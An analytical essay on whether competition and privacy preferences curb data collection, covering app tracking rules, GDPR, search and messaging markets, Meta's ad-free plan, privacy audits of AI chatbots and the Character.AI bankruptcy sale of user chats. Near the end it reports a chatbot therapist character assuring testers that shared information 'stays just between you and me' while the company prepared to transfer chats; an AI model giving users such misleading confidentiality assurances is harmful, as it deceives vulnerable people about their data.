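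Duch-Brown, Genakos and Lyu (2026) found in *Is data privacy a losing game?* that the prompt raised revenue per player among the top 5,000 mobile games in the United States. Developers redesigned their in-app purchase menus and released more major updates, but did not raise prices. These games could replace income from tracking with income that did not depend on personal data. However, fewer new games entered the market, and it became more concentrated. Cheyre and colleagues found only a brief drop in entry, but they looked at all apps over a shorter period.

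The prompt's design may soon change. Apple has faced complaints that the prompt burdens other developers unfairly. France's competition authority fined it €150 million in 2025, and Italy's fined it about €99 million. Subscription Insider's *Apple to Change App Tracking Rules After German Probe* reports that in August 2026 Germany's authority made Apple's commitments to revise the consent process binding. These revisions could change refusal rates even if people's preferences stay the same.

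### A ban that left users no choice

In May 2019 Google announced a ban on targeted advertising in children's Android apps and gave developers until September to comply. Users got no new choices or information, so this case shows the effect of a ban alone. In *Ban Targeted Advertising?*, Kircher and Foerderer (2024) compared games rated suitable from age 10, which had to comply, with similar games rated from age 13, which did not.

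The affected games became 16.7% less likely to receive a new feature in a given month and 10.9% more likely to disappear from the store. Their developers released 36.3% fewer new games and moved effort to games where they could still target ads. The fall in new features was about twice as large among young firms and firms with few other products. But games in the top tenth for quality and demand received more updates than before, perhaps because they could earn money in other ways or had weaker competition.

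Huang and Sankar's model also predicts lower quality when providers earn less from data. But its two providers always stay in the market, whereas many of these developers abandoned their games. Kircher and Foerderer note that children have little money to spend, which makes advertising revenue hard to replace. That probably explains much of the difference between what happened to these games and what happened to the leading games after Apple's prompt.

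### When those who stay become more valuable

GDPR requires companies that rely on consent to get informed, specific and unambiguous permission to process personal data. In *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied a firm that places ads on travel websites around the world and tries to predict which visitors will buy. It recognises visitors by cookies, small files stored in their browsers. The researchers compared its records for major European countries with those for countries where GDPR did not apply.

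The number of cookies the firm saw fell by 12.5%, but the remaining visitors were 8% more trackable, meaning the firm was more likely to see the same visitor again.

For example, suppose ten people each visit a travel site three times. Nine keep their cookies, and one deletes them after every visit, so that person looks like three different visitors. The firm sees 12 apparent visitors, nine of whom return. After GDPR, the tenth person refuses consent and no longer appears in the records. The firm now sees nine visitors, all of whom return. Its count has fallen by 25% although only 10% of people refused, and its remaining data is cleaner because no one is counted more than once.

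Cleaner data is worth more to advertisers. If the tenth person clicked on an ad during the first visit and booked a hotel during the third, the advertiser saw a click but no sale. Once such people leave the data, a larger share of the recorded clicks lead to recorded sales, so ads look more effective and advertisers bid more for them. Aridor and colleagues found that revenue dropped as soon as people began to opt out, but bids then rose. The overall fall in revenue was small enough to be due to chance. The data may also have improved because loyal customers trust a site more and so consent more readily, but the researchers think the rise in bids fits the first explanation better.

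A provider that loses 12.5% of its trackable users earns as much as before if the rest become 14.3% more valuable. The rise in bids therefore relieves the pressure that refusals put on a provider. The people most likely to refuse were already hard to track and worth little to advertisers, so the provider gains little by improving its practices to win them back. In Huang and Sankar's model, earning more from each unit of data would even lead both providers to collect more.

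People who withdraw make those who stay easier to track, which is the opposite of Acemoglu and colleagues' data externality. Whether this harms the users who stay depends on how firms use the data. They may welcome more relevant travel ads, but a firm could also use the data to charge some customers more.

The 12.5% figure reflects all three causes. GDPR made refusal a legal right, and publicity about the law may have made people think more about privacy, as Aridor and colleagues acknowledge. Some websites did not comply, which probably reduced the number of refusals.

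### Fewer apps and fewer vendors

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that GDPR also drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the entry of new ones. The paper's model of the market implies that the law reduced the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy. European apps did become less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

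The size of these effects is uncertain because there is no good comparison group. Bian and colleagues point out that GDPR affected practically every app, either directly or because developers applied the European rules elsewhere. MediaPost's *GDPR Has A Chilling Effect On App Development, Paper States* reports that the number of apps in the sample peaked at 2.8 million in the last quarter of 2017, some months before the law took effect, and fell by almost a million by the end of 2018. Some developers may have left early to avoid the law, but other causes could have contributed.

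Websites use outside technology vendors for advertising and measuring traffic. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) found that GDPR made this vendor market more concentrated, and Aridor and colleagues report that the change favoured Google and Facebook. Suppose a website shares data with Google and three small vendors, then drops two of the small vendors. Fewer companies receive its visitors' data, but Google's share of the site's vendors rises from a quarter to a half. Visitors gain some privacy, but the company best placed to combine their data with other records faces less competition.

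In the app store studies by Kesler, Kummer and Schulte and by Wang, apps asked for more data when they had fewer rivals. A law that directly reduces data use could therefore partly undo that reduction if it also weakens competition.

### Where people worry more about their data

None of these changes was meant to change how much people value privacy, but Bian and colleagues also compared the effect of Apple's labels across 90 countries. Downloads fell more in countries where more people said they worried about how companies use their personal data. They fell less where privacy law was stronger, perhaps because people there felt the law already protected them. Both patterns are only correlations, but the first supports the idea that a higher t makes users more responsive to what providers do.

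Bian and colleagues' figures for ten large markets do not show the expected pattern of providers collecting less data where users respond more. Downloads of the most data-hungry apps fell by around 20% in the United States and Canada and 12% in Britain, while users in Germany, France, Italy, South Korea and Russia did not react strongly. Yet among apps available in only one country, those in the United States collected considerably more data than the rest, followed by those in Canada, Germany, Britain and France.

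Developers may earn more from data in the United States, or American law may restrict them less. Users there may also have reacted more strongly because the labels disclosed more data collection. Ten countries are too few to separate these explanations, but there is no sign across them that developers collected less data where users objected more.

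## Search engines, messaging apps and social networks over time

The studies of labels and prompts mostly cover a few months or years. Search engines, messaging apps and social networks have longer histories, which can show whether a large provider changed its practices after its users grew worried or began to leave.

### Google and DuckDuckGo

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that the US government was obtaining data from Google and other internet companies. DuckDuckGo was then five years old and had almost no share of the US search market. The table shows what has happened since, using averages that *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* calculates from StatCounter's monthly figures. StatCounter counts the visits search engines send to other websites.

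| US share | Google | Bing | Yahoo | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 80.16% | 9.67% | 8.42% | 0.05% |
| 2017 | 87.23% | 6.60% | 5.01% | 0.53% |
| 2021 | 88.11% | 5.96% | 3.07% | 2.42% |
| 2023 | 88.57% | 6.64% | 2.45% | 1.93% |
| 2025 | 86.10% | 7.98% | 2.99% | 2.32% |
| 2026 (to September) | 85.39% | 9.53% | 2.77% | 1.73% |

DuckDuckGo's share grew nearly fiftyfold between 2013 and 2021, but that was a gain of only about two percentage points, while Google gained eight. Both grew while Yahoo and Bing shrank. Some people no doubt left Google for DuckDuckGo, but Google gained more users than it lost.

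Google has lost about three percentage points since 2023. Almost all of that went to Bing, and DuckDuckGo's share fell slightly. StatCounter does not count AI assistants, so Google's share of the questions people ask may have fallen more than the table shows. Worldwide, Google had 89.94% of the market in September 2026 and DuckDuckGo had 0.74%.

DuckDuckGo attracted attention in May 2026, when Google put more AI into its search results. Daily growth in US installations of DuckDuckGo's app peaked at 30.5%, according to Private Internet Access' *What Every Search Engine Really Knows About You*. Visits to its AI-free search page also rose, according to PC Gamer's *DuckDuckGo's AI-free search saw nearly 28 percent more visits*. These users seem to have been avoiding AI rather than tracking. Still, DuckDuckGo's average US share for the first nine months of 2026 was a quarter lower than in 2025.

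Google has increased its use of personal data in some ways and reduced it in others. It began combining more data in 2016, but since 2020 it has deleted new users' activity data after 18 months by default. In January 2020 it announced that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people between websites, but it abandoned that plan in 2024. New privacy laws, changes to rival browsers and pressure from Britain's competition regulator are all more likely to have influenced these decisions than competition from a search engine with 2% of the market.

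### A share too small for the model

Since Huang and Sankar use Google and DuckDuckGo as their example, we can ask what their model would need to produce the real market shares. Under even tolerances, the low-risk provider's share depends on how much more the high-risk provider earns per user without personal data. Write k for this advantage as a fraction of the largest one their theorem allows. Their formula then becomes

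low-risk provider's share = (1 − k)/2.

Counting only Google and DuckDuckGo, DuckDuckGo's market share is 0.8% worldwide and 2.0% in the United States. Google's advantage would therefore have to be 98% of the maximum worldwide and 96% in the United States.

But the equilibrium breaks down long before that. As in the earlier example, a high-risk provider with a large enough advantage would rather take the whole market. Measured in units of ctε̄, it earns 3(1 + k)²/16 by staying where it is and 9k/16 + (1 + 3k)²/64 by taking the whole market. The two are equal when

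3k² − 18k + 11 = 0,

which gives a k of about 0.69. The other parameters have dropped out, so this limit applies whatever the privacy valuation, the costs or the value of data. The private provider in a stable market of this kind always has at least 15% of users. DuckDuckGo has never come near that.

Differences in income still matter. DuckDuckGo said in 2021 that it took in more than $100 million a year, and jitendra.co's *DuckDuckGo Usage Stats* still gives that figure in 2026. Alphabet reported about $149 billion from search in 2021. For each percentage point of the world search market, Google earned up to ten times as much as DuckDuckGo. Personal data explains only some of that gap, because Google also has more advertisers bidding for each ad. Neither company reports how much it would earn without using personal data.

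### Defaults and the American search case

The model omits that most people never choose a search engine. Google pays Apple, Samsung and Mozilla tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine on their phones and browsers, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had used such exclusive agreements to illegally maintain monopolies in search and search advertising, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Google LLC* (2025) recounts.

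DuckDuckGo's *Google Built a Monopoly on Search Defaults and Will Do It Again* argues that these agreements harmed privacy as well as competition. Google is the default at about 70% of the places where Americans start a search, and many people who care about privacy use it only because it is the default. Even DuckDuckGo users who recommend it to their friends say they have not changed the default on all their devices. DuckDuckGo has an interest in this explanation, but the explanation is consistent with Allcott and colleagues' estimate that about a third of users stay with whatever search engine they have.

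In its 2020 complaint, the US Justice Department listed privacy among the ways Google's conduct had made search worse. But the court based its 2024 ruling on Google's distribution agreements, not on a measurement of how much privacy users lost. The most relevant evidence in the ruling is about quality in general. Google found in a 2020 study that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. Taking more data would probably put even less revenue at risk, because people can see poor results but not what happens to their data.

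The court also recognised that Google had kept its position partly by lawful means, mainly by having the best product, according to the California Lawyers Association. It refused to make Google sell Chrome or show users a choice of search engines, and it let Google keep paying for default placement, but it ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals. Both sides have appealed. Privacy International argues in *Which comes first, the Google search monopoly or the data?* that sharing the data does little for competitors and raises privacy questions. A remedy for weak competition could therefore spread users' data more widely.

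Choice screens have had little effect so far. Android phones in Europe have shown one since 2020, yet Google still handles about nine in ten searches there. At first, Google auctioned the places on the screen. DuckDuckGo complained that it could not compete because it did not exploit its users' data for profit. Such an auction favours the companies that earn the most from each user, so heavy data use can help a company gain market share. Google made the places free in 2021, but people still had to choose an unfamiliar search engine over Google.

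### WhatsApp's 2021 notice

In January 2021 WhatsApp, which Facebook had bought in 2014, told its roughly two billion users to accept a new privacy policy by 8 February or lose access to the app. The policy mainly concerned messages between people and businesses. WhatsApp had been sharing some account data with Facebook since 2016, but it still encrypted personal messages so that neither it nor Facebook could read them. Many people nevertheless took the notice to mean that Facebook would start reading their conversations.

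Users reacted quickly. Telegram said it gained 25 million users in three days. Signal, which is run by a non-profit, had about 7.5 million downloads in five days, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. WhatsApp postponed the deadline to 15 May and ran a campaign to explain the policy. The policy still went ahead, though WhatsApp later dropped its threat to restrict the accounts of people who had not accepted it.

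Too few users stayed away from WhatsApp to matter, and by 2025 the app had more than three billion monthly users. Many of the people who installed Signal or Telegram must have kept WhatsApp as well, because a messaging app is useful only if the people you want to reach are on it. Someone in a family chat of 20 people can install Signal in a minute, but the chat can move there only if the other 19 install it too. Few people changed search engines either, even though they could do so without anyone else switching.

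The episode shows that a sudden rise in concern can make a very large provider respond. WhatsApp changed the policy's timing, the way it explained the policy and the penalty for refusing it, but hardly changed what it did with the data. In November 2024, India's competition authority fined Meta (formerly Facebook) for giving users no real choice over the policy.

Not everyone who left WhatsApp got better protection. Signal encrypts every conversation so that only the participants can read it, but Telegram does this only in chats that users make secret. People who switched from WhatsApp to ordinary Telegram chats gave up some of the protection they were worried about losing.

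### Facebook's early promises

Facebook is the best-known case of a company that promised privacy when it was small and used much more data once it was large. Srinivasan (2019), a lawyer and former advertising executive, argued in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* that competition explains the change. When Facebook opened in 2004, it had to win users from MySpace and other networks. It limited membership to people with university email addresses and promised not to use cookies to collect private information.

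Users could still make Facebook back down in 2007, when its Beacon program began telling people's friends what they had bought on other websites. After protests, Facebook apologised and let people turn Beacon off, and it closed the program two years later. In 2010 it introduced a "Like" button that other websites could add to their pages, which sent Facebook a record of visits to those pages. Facebook first said it would not use these records to target ads, but in 2014 it announced that it would. By then MySpace had collapsed and most other early rivals were gone. Srinivasan concludes that people wanted privacy as much as before but no longer had another network to switch to.

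The order of events fits her argument, but it also fits other explanations. Targeted advertising became far more profitable in those years, which in Huang and Sankar's model would lead even closely matched rivals to take more data. Facebook also went public in 2012 and came under pressure to increase revenue. One company's history is not enough to separate these causes.

Blankertz compared independent ratings of Facebook's privacy policy with the number of Facebook users over a longer period. The ratings did not follow the number of users in any simple way. The policy was rated lower in early 2019 than in 2004, but in between the rating was at times higher and at times lower than at either date. Such ratings may miss changes in what the company does. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission.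 Blankertz notes that in 2018, after the scandal, Facebook told investors that putting privacy first had had some effect on revenue growth. If that statement was accurate, public anger brought about some costly change, although regulators were also investigating the company at the time.

In 2019 Germany's competition authority ruled that Facebook (now Meta) had abused its dominance by requiring users to let it combine their data from different services and websites. After five years of litigation, Meta gave users more control over whether it combined their data, and the authority closed the case in 2024.

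### What the Meta judgment says about leaving

*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, contains much of what outsiders know about how Facebook's users respond to changes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, argued that Meta had illegally kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that Meta has no monopoly today because TikTok and YouTube compete with it. The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026, according to Wikiwand's *FTC v. Meta*.

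Because Facebook has always been free, the FTC tried to show that Meta had lowered its quality rather than raised its price. It pointed to the growing number of ads, users' falling opinion of the company and a lack of investment in posts from friends. Weaker privacy was not one of its main arguments about quality, so the judgment does not decide whether a lack of competition led Facebook to collect more data.

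The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a useful test of what happens when concern rises. It caused the largest fall in users' opinion of Facebook in the company's history. Yet an internal Meta study found that such opinions had no significant and consistent effect on how much people posted, commented or "liked", or on the company's advertising revenue. The FTC took this as a sign that unhappy users could not leave. Judge Boasberg concluded that the opinion surveys mostly measured the company's reputation in the news, and that users were able to go elsewhere.

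Users have moved to rival services for reasons other than privacy. After TikTok arrived in the United States, young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. Meta estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok used Facebook 17% to 26% less because of it. Meta responded by adding short videos, called Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. In an experiment, Instagram users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than those who did not. Reels carried fewer ads, so Meta gave up revenue in the short term to keep its users.

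Meta was losing users to TikTok and gave up income to make its service more attractive, which is the mechanism Huang and Sankar's claim relies on. But TikTok offered better entertainment, not better privacy, so Meta changed its videos and not its data practices. TikTok also builds its feed by recording what each person watches, so people who moved there did not obviously give up less data. To compete, Meta also had to predict what each user would like.

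Boasberg's judgment even treats some uses of data as improvements. He reasoned that more ads need not make an app worse if they are more relevant, and Meta makes them relevant by tracking how each person responds. Meta also adjusts the number of ads for each person, showing more to people who are unlikely to use the app less as a result. A company that can tell which users might leave has less need to improve its terms for everyone. By contrast, each provider in Huang and Sankar's model offers all its users the same level of risk, so the users who might leave also protect those who would stay.

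The law required the FTC to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, so the court did not decide whether a separate market for social networking existed in 2012, 2014 or 2020. Srinivasan's account of the earlier years could therefore be right even if the appeals court upholds the judgment.

### Paying to avoid the ads

In November 2023 Meta began selling ad-free subscriptions to Facebook and Instagram in the European Union for €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone. A year later it cut these prices to €5.99 and €7.99. Fewer than one user in 10,000 had subscribed, according to testimony in the FTC's case. In Markovich and Yehezkel's numerical example of a provider with both free and paid plans, 70% of people pay.

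The court read the low take-up as a sign that people hardly mind Meta's ads, and compared it with the $17.99 a month that Netflix charges for its ad-free plan. That comparison is rather generous to Meta, because a Netflix subscription also pays for the programmes, whereas paying Facebook only removes the ads from a service that is already free.

It is harder to tell from this figure how much people care about privacy. Almost nobody will pay €6 a month for the subscription, but it only stops Meta from using people's data for ads. Meta still collects data to run the service. Those who distrust the company most may have already left, or may not believe that paying would help. People in Lin's experiment put only small average values on single pieces of information, so many people could care about their data and still refuse a monthly bill.

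The terms have since changed because of regulators rather than lost users. When Meta cut the price in November 2024, it also added a free version with ads that were less personalised. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million because the earlier choice, between paying and agreeing to full personalisation, broke the EU's Digital Markets Act. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to give users a clearer choice from January 2026. They could share all their data and see fully personalised ads, or share less and see ads with limited personalisation. Both options would be free. The share of users who choose less personalisation would measure privacy preferences much better than subscriptions do, because they don't have to pay to refuse full personalisation.

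### Apple and Signal

Much of Apple's income does not depend on personal data. iPhones brought in about half of its $416 billion revenue in the 2025 financial year. Apple can therefore advertise privacy as a reason to buy its phones, and its tracking prompt mostly reduced other companies' advertising income.

Apple's income depends on personal data more than it appears to. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in the Safari browser, according to evidence in the search case. Google earned that money partly by targeting ads at iPhone users. Apple also sells ads in its own app store. A company that exploits little data itself can therefore still profit when another company exploits a lot.

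Competition authorities have objected to how Apple applies its privacy rules. France's authority accepted the aim of Apple's tracking prompt but found that the prompt forced other developers to ask users for consent more than once, while Apple's own apps faced lighter requirements. Germany's authority was concerned that Apple defines tracking as combining data from different companies, which leaves Apple free to combine data from its own store, accounts and devices. Apple replied that the prompt gives people control over their data, that its rules apply to every developer including itself, and that consumers and privacy groups support them.

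Blankertz describes a similar complaint about Apple, made before the prompt existed by Tile, which makes tags for finding lost objects. She judged in 2020 that when a dominant company sets the rules on data for everybody else, the harm to competition is evident but the benefit to privacy is unclear. The prompt did later reduce tracking between companies. But most of the restrictions fall on other companies, so Apple is a weak example of a provider that takes less data because its users might leave.

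Signal depends on donations and on a loan from Brian Acton, one of WhatsApp's founders. The tax filings of Signal's foundation show that the loan had reached about $105 million by the end of 2018. In 2023 Signal estimated that it would need about $50 million a year by 2025. Signal keeps almost no information about its users because it is a non-profit organisation that exists to provide private messaging, not because of competition. It would presumably collect as little if people cared less about privacy. But privacy preferences can still matter through donations, because a small number of people who care strongly can pay for a private service that everybody else uses for free. Huang and Sankar's model leaves out this possibility.

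WhatsApp, Signal's much larger rival, finished introducing Signal's encryption method for all its users' messages in 2016, two years after Facebook bought WhatsApp. This is one of the clearest cases of a very large free service choosing to see less of its users' data. WhatsApp's founders wanted encryption, and Snowden's revelations had made surveillance a public issue. The decision also cost WhatsApp little by industry standards, because it showed no ads at the time and did not make money from the content of messages.

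## Audits of AI assistants

Many people now ask AI chatbots questions that they would once have typed into a search engine. A chat usually reveals more than a search. Someone who looks up a drug's side effects shows an interest in the drug, but in a chat they may also explain why they take it and what other health problems they have. Auditors have studied chatbots by reading what providers say they do with chats and by recording what users' browsers send.

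### Training on chats by default

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 privacy policies, help pages and notices from six American developers, which by some estimates have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They found that all six appear to train their AI models on people's chats by default. For Amazon, this is an inference from a notice inside its chatbot, which says that Amazon may use people's interactions to improve its AI models. Amazon's privacy policies do not mention AI training.

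The table shows the policies as of May 2025, updated for a change that Anthropic made that September.

| | Can users refuse training? | How long does the developer keep chats? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Not stated | Indefinitely, for at least some chats |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | 5 years, or 30 days for users who refuse training |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, but the route is unclear | 18 months by default, or 3 years if a human has reviewed the chat |
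| Meta (Meta AI) | Not stated | Indefinitely |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | For a limited time |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Indefinitely, for at least some chats |

Even the developers that limit how long they keep chats appear to keep some indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. Several developers changed their policies while King and colleagues were studying them, so the details go out of date quickly.

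Anthropic made the largest change. It had been the only one of the six providers to get users' explicit agreement before training on their chats, but in August 2025 it announced that it would train on chats unless users opted out. The change brought its default in line with those of its less private rivals.

Defaults matter because few people change them. Suppose 5% of users change the default. A developer that lets people opt out can train on the chats of 95% of its users, while one that asks them to opt in can train on the chats of only 5%, even if both have users with the same privacy preferences. OpenAI also labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues regard as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing.

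The developers also differ in what data they use. Microsoft says it removes names, email addresses and other identifying details before training, and it excludes the contents of uploaded files. It also trains on data from its search engine and news site, and on how people respond to its ads. Meta uses people's posts and photos from its other services, but not their private messages. Ranking the two companies by data-use risk is hard without deciding how much each practice matters.

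### When chats make the product better

In Huang and Sankar's model, data improves a service only by earning money the provider can spend on quality. AI developers also use chats directly to improve their models. King and colleagues report that developers admit they have already collected as much English text from the web as they can, which makes their users' conversations more valuable.

The earlier extension of the model, in which each unit of risk also adds β units of quality, shows how this could hide the effect of stronger privacy preferences. In the worked example, raising t from 0.7 to 0.8 reduces the high-risk provider's risk from 4.68 to 4.49. If chats become useful for training at the same time, so that β rises from zero to 0.05, the provider's risk falls only to 4.65. Users' stronger preferences still hold data use down, but anyone comparing the provider's practices before and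 after would see almost no change.

Training differs from this extension because one person's chats improve the model for everybody. A user who opts out still gets a model trained on other people's conversations, so opting out makes almost no difference to the quality they get, and anyone who minds training even slightly has a reason to do it. If everyone opted out, though, the model might get worse for them all. A large provider also has more chats to train on, which could give it the kind of advantage Google has over small search engines on rare queries.

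Leaving a provider also protects a person's privacy less once the provider has trained a model on their chats. The provider can delete the conversations, but the model may retain information from them.

### Does other income reduce data use?

Business customers get much better privacy terms than consumers. OpenAI, for example, does not train on data from organisations unless they opt in, and King and colleagues found that developers typically exempt business customers from training. Businesses have trade secrets to protect and lawyers to read the contract, and they spend enough that losing them would be costly, so they meet the conditions for Huang and Sankar's claim far better than most consumers do. But developers have met their demands with separate terms that they have not extended to users of the free chatbots.

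Among the six developers, those that earn more from subscriptions or business customers do not consistently use less consumer data. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and their policies are unclear about how to refuse training. Amazon, which earns most of its money from shopping and cloud computing, says even less about training. Anthropic earned its money from subscriptions and business customers rather than ads when it changed its default.

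Fainmesser and colleagues' model of usage-driven businesses may explain why a developer might train on chats even if its income does not depend on advertising. A developer needs a good AI model to sell subscriptions, and training on chats can help improve it.

Some providers outside the six use less personal data. Apple does not train its models on users' data, and Proton, which sells encrypted email and other privacy services, keeps no logs of chats. Tinfoil runs models inside secure hardware designed so that users can verify that their chats stay private. People can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its files, and run it on their own computers without sending their chats to anyone. Apple and Proton fit the idea that income from other sources allows a company to use less personal data. But both advertise privacy to attract customers, so their income partly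 depends on keeping data use low.

### What browsers send to other companies

In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) measured part of what chatbot companies do in practice, rather than what their privacy policies allow. They opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each and recorded the traffic from the browser. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company.

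Three of the assistants, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent the question and parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, which records what visitors see so that a website's owner can replay it. Their privacy policies name some outside companies but not Clarity, so even a user who read the whole policy would not have known that Clarity received this data.

Other chatbots shared less. Fifteen sent outside companies the web address or identifier of the conversation, which lets the recipient connect different records to the same chat but does not contain the text. If anyone with the address can open the chat, the recipient could read it too. Claude's page sent the user's name, email address and a page title containing words from the question to Intercom, a customer-support software provider, even though the user had not asked for support. Anthropic's policy discloses many of the outside companies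 it uses.

Most of these leaks came from how providers had set up their websites. Providers could, for instance, hide the text of chats from recording tools or keep users' questions out of page titles. Jazlan and colleagues point out that these changes wouldn't require giving up analytics or advertising altogether. The changes would probably cost little revenue, so even a weak preference for privacy should be enough to bring them about if users could see the leaks. The leaks persist, which suggests that poor information is at least part of the problem.

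Advertising gives providers another reason to track people. By April 2026 both ChatGPT and Copilot had introduced ads. But a chatbot can choose ads based only on the current conversation, as DuckDuckGo does with the current search, so ads alone do not show how much personal data a provider uses. Providers can also combine ads with subscriptions, as in Llanes and Madio's model.

### Three chatbots with no outside contacts

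Gemini, Meta AI and DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai contacted no outside companies during the test, but they are not equally private. The test shows which other companies receive data from the browser, but gives little information about what the chatbot's owner does with that data.

Gemini sent a page title containing words from the question to Google Analytics. This did not count as sharing with a third party because Google owns both services, but it would have if a small company's chatbot had sent the same title. Meta AI likewise loaded material from Facebook's servers. In October 2025 TechCrunch reported that Meta planned to sell targeted ads based on people's AI chats, which it can do without passing the chats to anyone else.

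In a 2025 comparison of ten chatbots by the security firm Surfshark, which King and colleagues cite, Meta AI and Gemini collected the most types of data. Both were among the three best performers on outside sharing. Large companies own advertising and analytics services that smaller ones must get from others, so a measure based only on third parties makes the large companies look better than they should.

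Duck.ai removes the user's IP address before passing questions to other companies' AI models. Jazlan and colleagues describe it as a clear outlier because it does not track its users. The test did not detect that Duck.ai shares questions with these companies, because it forwards them from its own servers, not from the user's browser. Someone who types their name and address into a question could still reveal who they are to the AI companies.

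Other chatbots can also route data through their own servers. Copilot sends recordings to Clarity through a Microsoft address, and ChatGPT sends data to its own website in formats associated with two outside analytics firms. Counting only direct contacts with outside firms may therefore understate how much information the companies share.

### Private chats

Seven of the 20 chatbots offered a private or temporary mode, somewhat like a browser's incognito window. When Jazlan and colleagues repeated the question in this mode, they found no sign that any outside company received the chat's content or the user's identity. Five of the seven still contacted outside companies, but only three companies in total.

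The improvement may be slightly smaller than it looks, because the researchers started recording when they opened the private chat and so missed anything the website had already sent while loading in its normal mode. The provider also still receives the conversation. According to King and colleagues, OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days and Google for three, though neither trains on them.

Users usually give up some quality when they choose a private chat, because it does not use the assistant's stored information about them and does not stay in their history. The notices shown when someone opens a private chat mainly cover storage, training and personalisation, and do not mention the reduction in tracking, so users may not know about it.

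Private modes let a provider keep its most privacy-sensitive users without changing its default for everyone else. Suppose an assistant earns $1 from each of its 100 users, and training on a user's chats is worth another 20 cents. Some users will leave if the provider trains on their chats but will stay if they can use a private mode.

| Users who would leave | Train on all chats | Train on no chats | Offer a private mode |
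|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $108 | $100 | $118 |
| 30 | $84 | $100 | $114 |

If 10 of a provider's 100 users would leave over training on their chats, the provider trains on the other 90 users' chats whether or not it has a private mode. If 30 would leave and it can't offer a private mode, it would do best to stop training altogether, which protects everyone's chats. With a private mode, those 30 no longer have a reason to leave, so the provider keeps all its users and trains on the chats of the other 70.

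Private modes can also reduce data use, because some people who would never leave a service over privacy will use a private chat if it takes one click. Which effect is larger depends on how many such people there are. Either way, stronger preferences would mainly lead more people to use the private mode and would change the default little.

### A policy that users reversed

OpenAI once let search engines index chats that users had shared with others, so strangers could find them through a search. King and colleagues report that OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash. As with WhatsApp's postponed deadline, a sudden rise in concern made a very large provider respond, but OpenAI went further by ending the practice.

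The harm was unusually easy to see because anyone could search for the chats, and OpenAI probably lost little by ending the practice. It continued to train on chats by default, which is harder for users to observe and more valuable to the company. The backlash did not end the practice at all providers. King and colleagues found that Amazon's Nova also made shared chats available to search engines, though without the user's name.

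### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, including some that present themselves as therapists or doctors. Jones reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026) that one therapist character told testers from two consumer groups that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". The company's privacy policy said it did not sell personal information for money.

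The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer might want its users' chats. A healthy company can have reason to keep its promises so that users stay, but this company now had much less reason to do so.

Two days after the filing, 40 state and district attorneys general warned the court about this problem. In 2025, Character.AI had stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The attorneys general pointed out that such restrictions were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They also set nine conditions for any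 buyer. The standard sale contract the company filed in November contained none of them (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data. Many privacy policies let a company hand over its users' data if it sells the whole business, so a promise not to sell data may not protect users in such a sale.

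On 16 November the company signed a $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm created three days earlier. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) sets out its terms:

- The court had to let the chats and account data move to the buyer without anyone's further consent.
- The company's assurances about privacy and the treatment of minors would expire when the sale closed.
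- The buyer made no promises about privacy or safety after that.
- The court could not impose duties on the buyer that it had not accepted.

A week later, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and it could resell the data. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The chats included discussions of self-harm and eating disorders, and each was linked to the user's profile and IP address. The attorneys general wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

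The court did impose some scrutiny. Nguyen reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) that Oregon's attorney general secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of user data. The judge also accepted Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder only on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

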